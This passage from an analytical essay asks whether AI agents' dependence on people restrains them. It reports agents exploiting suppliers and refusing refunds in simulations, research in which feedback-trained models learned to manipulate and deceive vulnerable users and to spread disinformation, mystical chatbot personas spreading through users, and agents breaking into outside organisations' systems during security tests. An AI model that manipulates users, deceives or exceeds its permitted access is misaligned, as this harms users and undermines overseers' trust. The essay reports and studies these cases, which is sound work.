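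These agents depended on having suppliers and customers, but not on any particular one. A year is long enough for a good supplier to be worth keeping, but only if other suppliers are worse, and Opus 4.6 could take its 40 per cent discount and then buy elsewhere. Similarly, refusing a refund saves money immediately, and hurts the agent later only if the customer remembers and there are too few new customers to replace them.

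The models may also have known that nobody in the simulation was real. Fable 5's phrase "even in a simulation" suggests that it had at least considered this. Days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs warned that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a test from a real business, so we can't assume they would behave better in a real one.

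Some agents already run real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in various offices, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Their agents can pay Andon Labs to restock the shelves, which they cannot do themselves. The agents therefore depend on humans, but they need only one supplier of labour, which also owns the experiment and can end it.

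An agent running a real shop can also benefit from patience. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, another of Andon Labs' agents, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on one event to gain exposure.

### Training that rewards the next click

A system can learn to exploit people without planning to. Developers often train chatbots to give answers users like, for instance by rewarding them for a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models this way with simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive.

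Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The models relied on users for approval, but an interest in total approval didn't protect every user, just as an interest in a country's total output needn't protect every town.

El and Zou (2025) found something similar in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained models to compete for sales, votes or attention from simulated audiences and measured what else changed.

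| Competition | What the models gained | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The large percentages are increases over the earlier rates, so they don't mean that most posts were false.

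A far-sighted seller might reject the first of these bargains. Suppose honest sales would stay constant indefinitely, while deception would raise sales by 6.3 per cent now but drive away some customers each year. If the seller could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, deception would stop being more profitable than honesty once it drove away about 0.3 per cent of customers a year. Training that rewards only the immediate sale can't teach a model to avoid that loss.

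Neither study shows an AI deciding to exploit people it knew it needed. The models produced whatever earned a reward, and the developers chose how far into the future the reward counted outcomes. This makes the results less alarming as evidence about the models' intentions, but more relevant to products already in use, since companies also have reasons to seek approval and sales. A company that depends on its customers for years could still train a system with a reward that counts only the current conversation.

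### Personas that spread through their users

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a forum post from September 2025, Adele Lopez collected public posts by people whose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT running GPT-4o, had taken on mystical personas during long conversations. The personas encouraged users to publish manifestos, campaign for AI rights and share prompts that could bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez compared the personas to parasites because they seemed to depend on their users to spread, at the users' expense.

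If the comparison is right, these personas depend completely on people, since they can reach a new chatbot only if a person copies the text. But that dependence doesn't give them much reason for restraint. A parasite that needs months to spread does badly if its host dies in a week, whereas a persona whose user posts its prompt on the first evening has already spread, whatever happens to that user later.

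The evidence is weak. People who lost interest after their chatbot said something mystical rarely post about it, so public posts can't show how common or harmful the personas were. It is also hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot was leading, because someone who wants a spiritual companion will encourage a chatbot to act like one, and the chatbot will tend to oblige. Prompts that people enjoy sharing will spread, as chain letters do, even if no persona wants them to.

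Users' attachment can keep a model running. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. This doesn't show that GPT-4o had tried to make itself indispensable.

### When agents broke into other organisations

People's power to restrict AI was more visible in 2026. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. Both companies then paused some of their training, and OpenAI later shelved a planned release over safety concerns. At that point people could still switch agents off, withhold computing power and decide which models to release.

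In Thompson's sanctions game, an AI holds back only if it expects to be punished and would lose by it. The agents that carried out the break-ins were trying to complete a task, and a pause in training weeks later could not make that attempt less successful. The pauses delayed the companies and cost them money, which gives them a reason to control their agents better. The threat of a pause would restrain an agent directly only if the agent cared what happened after its task was over.
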